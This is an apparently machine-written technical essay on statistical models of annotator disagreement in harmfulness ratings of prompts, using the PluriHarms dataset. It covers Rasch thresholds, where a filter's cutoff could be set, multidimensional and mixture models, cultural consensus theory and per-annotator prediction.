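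Another option is to avoid thresholds when collecting the data. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) separates differences in people's thresholds from differences in how they weigh the features of a text. Asking which of two texts is worse removes the differences in threshold but not the differences in weighing. It also removes any information about where people's thresholds are.

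### Where should a filter draw its line?

A filter has to block or allow each prompt, and a Rasch fit doesn't determine where on the scale the cutoff should be. A developer could pick a percentile of the annotators' thresholds and block every prompt that a person at that percentile would probably flag. If the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit, the 50th percentile is 0 and the 10th is −1.28, the threshold of someone who flags more readily than 90% of the panel.

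| Harmfulness of the prompt | Chance of a flag at the 50th percentile | Chance of a flag at the 10th percentile | Filter set at the 50th | Filter set at the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 86% | Block | Block |
| −0.5 | 38% | 69% | Allow | Block |
| −1.0 | 27% | 57% | Allow | Block |
| −2.0 | 12% | 33% | Allow | Allow |

Both filters use the same corrected scale. If the prompts' harmfulness had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the first filter would block half the prompts and the second would block 80%.

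The model can estimate how many people would object to an answer under each rule, but not how much their objections should count against the interests of the people whose questions the filter refuses. A service for children might reasonably use the 10th percentile, and a tool for security researchers something well above the 50th. When the mean threshold is set to zero, zero represents the average annotator on one panel, so it isn't a natural place to draw the line.

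With 100 annotators, we calculate a standard error of about 0.17 logits for the 10th percentile and 0.13 for the 50th. Excluding annotators can matter just as much. If a team removes the 5% of annotators with the lowest thresholds and the 5% with the highest, the 10th percentile rises to −1.08, which unintentionally makes the filter 0.2 logits more permissive.

A product could also set each user's cutoff at their own threshold. Twenty yes/no answers about borderline prompts would estimate that threshold with a standard error of about 0.45 logits. This keeps the differences in threshold but assumes that everyone would rank the prompts in the same order from most to least harmful. More flexible models drop that assumption but have many more parameters to estimate.

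### A separate threshold for each kind of content

The smallest change is to let each annotator's threshold depend on the kind of harm:

logit P(flag) = h − t(annotator, kind)

Each prompt still has one harmfulness value, but each annotator gets a separate threshold for each kind of harm. If PluriHarms had five kinds of harm with 30 borderline prompts each, each of these thresholds would have a standard error of about 0.37 logits. If people's thresholds for particular kinds of harm typically differed from their general threshold by 0.5 logits, a hierarchical model would pull each estimate about a third of the way back to the general threshold. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling, because the model shares information across annotators without treating them as identical, and they conclude that the most successful models in their survey use it.

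Each annotator rated too few prompts to support finer categories. Li and colleagues classified harmful actions in PluriHarms into 16 categories. If each prompt belonged to exactly one category and the categories were equally common, each annotator would rate about nine prompts per category. The standard error would then be 0.65 logits, and most of the apparent profiles would be noise.

Estimating one adjustment for a whole group of annotators, as the test for differential rater functioning does, is much more precise. But Xu and Jurgens warn that models built on demographic groups can exaggerate the boundaries between groups and hide the variation within each group.

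The model has a separate zero point for each kind of harm. Adding one logit to the harmfulness of all violent prompts and to every annotator's threshold for violence changes none of its predictions. To compare a violent prompt with one about fraud, the analyst therefore has to assume something like "the average annotator is equally strict about violence and fraud". Comparing two violent prompts doesn't require this assumption.

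### Several dimensions of harm

The earlier equation for violence and fraud is a multidimensional model with two dimensions:

logit P(flag) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ − t

For PluriHarms, this means 300 harmfulness values, 200 weights and 100 thresholds. Six of these 600 numbers are set by convention, which leaves 594 to estimate, compared with 249 in the Rasch model.

The dimensions don't come with names, and the data don't even determine their direction. Rotating the axes of the earlier example by 45 degrees gives an equally good description:

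| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Prompt B | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Weights of the violence-focused group | (1, 0.2) | (0.85, −0.57) |
| Weights of the fraud-focused group | (0.2, 1) | (0.85, 0.57) |

The first group's logit for prompt A is 2 in both versions, because 0.85 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 1.41 is 2 after rounding. In the original version, people give different weights to two kinds of harm, whereas in the rotated one they agree that A and B are equally harmful overall and differ only on a second dimension that contrasts fraud with violence. The analyst can't tell which description is right, however many annotators there are, and has to choose one, for example by requiring that purely violent prompts score zero on fraud.

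*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) solves this by allowing each annotator only one dimension. Ten people labeled 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The number of comments each person labeled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model, which uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve, divided the annotators into groups of six and four whose scales correlated at 0.60.

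Each of the two groups contains annotators with high thresholds and annotators with low ones, so the groups don't simply differ in threshold. The groups disagreed most about comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility. The annotators had similar social backgrounds, so demographic categories would probably not have revealed the split.

But the one-dimension rule also forces each annotator into a group, even if annotators' weights vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. The researchers' comparison of correlated and uncorrelated dimensions doesn't show that two scales predict new labels better than one.

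PluriHarms has half as many ratings as this study but ten times as many annotators. If 40 of them formed a group, a borderline prompt's position on their scale would have a standard error of at least 0.32 logits. Finding the group would be harder, because the residual analysis showed that a moderate difference on 30 prompts is only just visible in a table of this size.

### Hidden classes of annotators

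Jürgen Rost's mixture Rasch model of 1990 assumes that the panel consists of a few hidden classes, each with its own harmfulness values. For an annotator in class c,

logit P(flag) = h(c) − t

Annotators within a class can still have different thresholds, so a strict annotator and a lenient one belong to the same class if they rank the prompts in the same order. The model estimates the size of each class and the probability that each annotator belongs to it, which *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) calls soft classification. On that paper's exam data, a method that split people by known characteristics found the subgroups more successfully than this model did. That method would have less information to use in PluriHarms, where annotators' traits explain little.

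Each additional class of annotators means estimating another 149 distances between prompts. With two classes of 50 annotators each, a borderline prompt's position in each class has a standard error of at least 0.28 logits, even if we know which class each annotator belongs to, which we usually wouldn't. If the classes differed by one logit on 30 of the 150 prompts, we calculate that the model would put about one annotator in eight in the wrong class, even if we knew both sets of harmfulness values exactly.

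The analyst also has to choose the number of classes. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) tested a related model on simulated ratings from two classes. When fitted with one class, the model detected none of the real differences between the two. With three, it recovered the original classes no better than with two and tended to add false differences.

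Careless annotators can also look like a class with its own view. If their discrimination is half the usual value, all distances between prompts shrink by half, and a mixture model can fit these annotators as a second class. If plotting one class's harmfulness values against the other's gives a straight line with a flatter slope, the classes agree on the order of the prompts and differ only in noise. Answers that depend on one another are a further risk. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) concludes that a test previously analysed with a mixture Rasch model probably violated that model's assumptions.

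### One culture or several

Cultural consensus theory comes from anthropology, where a researcher may know neither the right answers to a set of questions nor which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that all informants share one answer key. An informant with competence D knows the answer to a fraction D of the questions and guesses the rest. For yes/no questions,

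P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/2

P(informants 1 and 2 agree) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

Doubling the rate of agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives D₁D₂. Three informants give three products, enough to find all three competences without an answer key. In a quiz with 40 true/false questions, students 2 and 5 agreed on 27 questions, students 2 and 9 on 25, and students 5 and 9 on 34. The products are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, which give competences of 0.35 for student 2, 0.99 for student 5 and 0.71 for student 9. Marking the same students against the real answers gives 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80.

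The model then weights each informant's answers by competence to infer the answer key. Using all 41 students' quiz responses, it recovered 39 of the 40 answers, missing one that most students had got wrong. Using only four students' responses, it recovered 37.

With safety labels, this model wrongly treats a high threshold as a lack of knowledge. The reluctant annotator described earlier flagged 40% of truly harmful prompts and 2% of safe ones. If half the prompts are harmful, this person's estimated competence is only 0.38. Allowing for biased guessing leaves that estimate unchanged and implies that the annotator nearly always guesses "safe". Romney and colleagues restrict the theory to shared beliefs and exclude "idiosyncratic preferences".

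Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, developed a version that fits PluriHarms much better. It allows several cultures, each with its own answer key, and works with slider ratings. If x is the rating divided by 100,

logit(x) = a × (T + error) + b

T is the answer of the annotator's culture for that prompt. The shift b moves all of a person's ratings up or down, so it works like a threshold with the sign reversed. The scaling factor a is large for people who use the ends of the slider and small for those who stay near the middle.

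In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people and 30 questions, the model put all 60 people in the right culture. Its estimates of the answers and of a and b correlated with the true values at 0.94 to 0.99. In other simulations it found cultures of six people with 30 questions, and cultures of 25 people with nine questions. PluriHarms is larger than any of these designs, but the simulations probably overstate how well the model would separate its annotators. The simulated cultures' answers were generated independently, whereas real groups of annotators probably agree that asking about the weather is harmless and asking how to traffic children is harmful. Anders and colleagues warn that their preliminary check, which counts the large eigenvalues of the correlations between people, can miss cultures that are small or highly correlated with one another.

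The model can also sort annotators into different cultures when they differ only in response style. It sets the average shift to zero within each culture, so it could describe a group that rates everything higher as a second culture instead of as people with low thresholds. Ratings at the ends of the slider could have a similar effect. Anders and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 and replace ratings of exactly 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999. On the PluriHarms slider, which runs from 0 to 100, the gap between ratings of 0 and 1 would then be 2.3 logits, as large as the gap between 50 and 91. Two groups that differ only in whether they give harmless prompts a 0 or a 1 could therefore look like two cultures.

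*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) estimates the number of cultures from the data. Its model also predicts each culture's answers from a numerical representation of the item, so it can rate items that nobody has judged. Across 40 datasets, the model estimated an average of 4.82 cultures, and always more than one. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings of new items the model explained in five of those datasets.

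| What people judged | Cultures found | Variance explained with one culture | Variance explained with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of leaders | 7 | 31% | 35% |
| How funny jokes are | 12 | 27% | 27% |
| Healthiness of food (laypeople) | 2 | 52% | 56% |
| Healthiness of food (experts) | 2 | 43% | 43% |
| Risks of daily activities | 2 | 26% | 32% |

Allowing for several cultures improved the predictions in most datasets, so some of the groups are probably real. But dividing joke raters into 12 cultures, or 19 food experts into two, did not visibly improve them. A method that finds several cultures everywhere would presumably find them in PluriHarms too. Before treating those cultures as real, an analyst should run the method on simulated ratings from a single culture with the same thresholds and slider habits.

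### Predicting each annotator

Machine-learning researchers often skip the scale altogether and predict individual ratings directly:

predicted rating = f(prompt, annotator)

A common type of model for predicting each annotator's ratings uses a language model to turn the prompt's text into a list of numbers, and learns another list for each annotator. With only one number per annotator, used as a threshold, the model would be close to the Rasch model. Longer lists can represent almost any pattern of views, but they are hard to interpret, and the model predicts ratings without placing prompts on a common scale of harm.

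Such predictions can make the choice of whose standards to follow explicit. Xu and Jurgens describe Jury Learning, a method that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the user choose the jury's composition, so a developer using it would have to decide whom to include.

In Li and colleagues' tests on PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings of 50 prompts more accurately when given that person's ratings of the other 100 (average error 0.196) than when given a written summary of their values (0.233). The summary apparently leaves out some of the information in the ratings.

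This design tests methods on new prompts rated by annotators already seen in training, so it can't show how well a method would work for a new user. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that even models trained with demographic information rely more on signals from individual annotators than on patterns that hold for a group. A test for new users would have to leave whole annotators out of training, say 20 of the 100, and then give the model only a few of their ratings.

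These methods also seem to work worst for the people perspectivists most want to represent. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, but not significantly worse for those who had given fewer ratings. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 times the square of the full rating range. On a 100-point slider, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25.

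Disagreement in that study includes careless answers as well as minority views, and no algorithm can predict random answers. But the average error can be low even when predictions for the least typical annotators are poor. Anyone who uses PluriHarms to justify a personalised filter should therefore report the error for those annotators separately.
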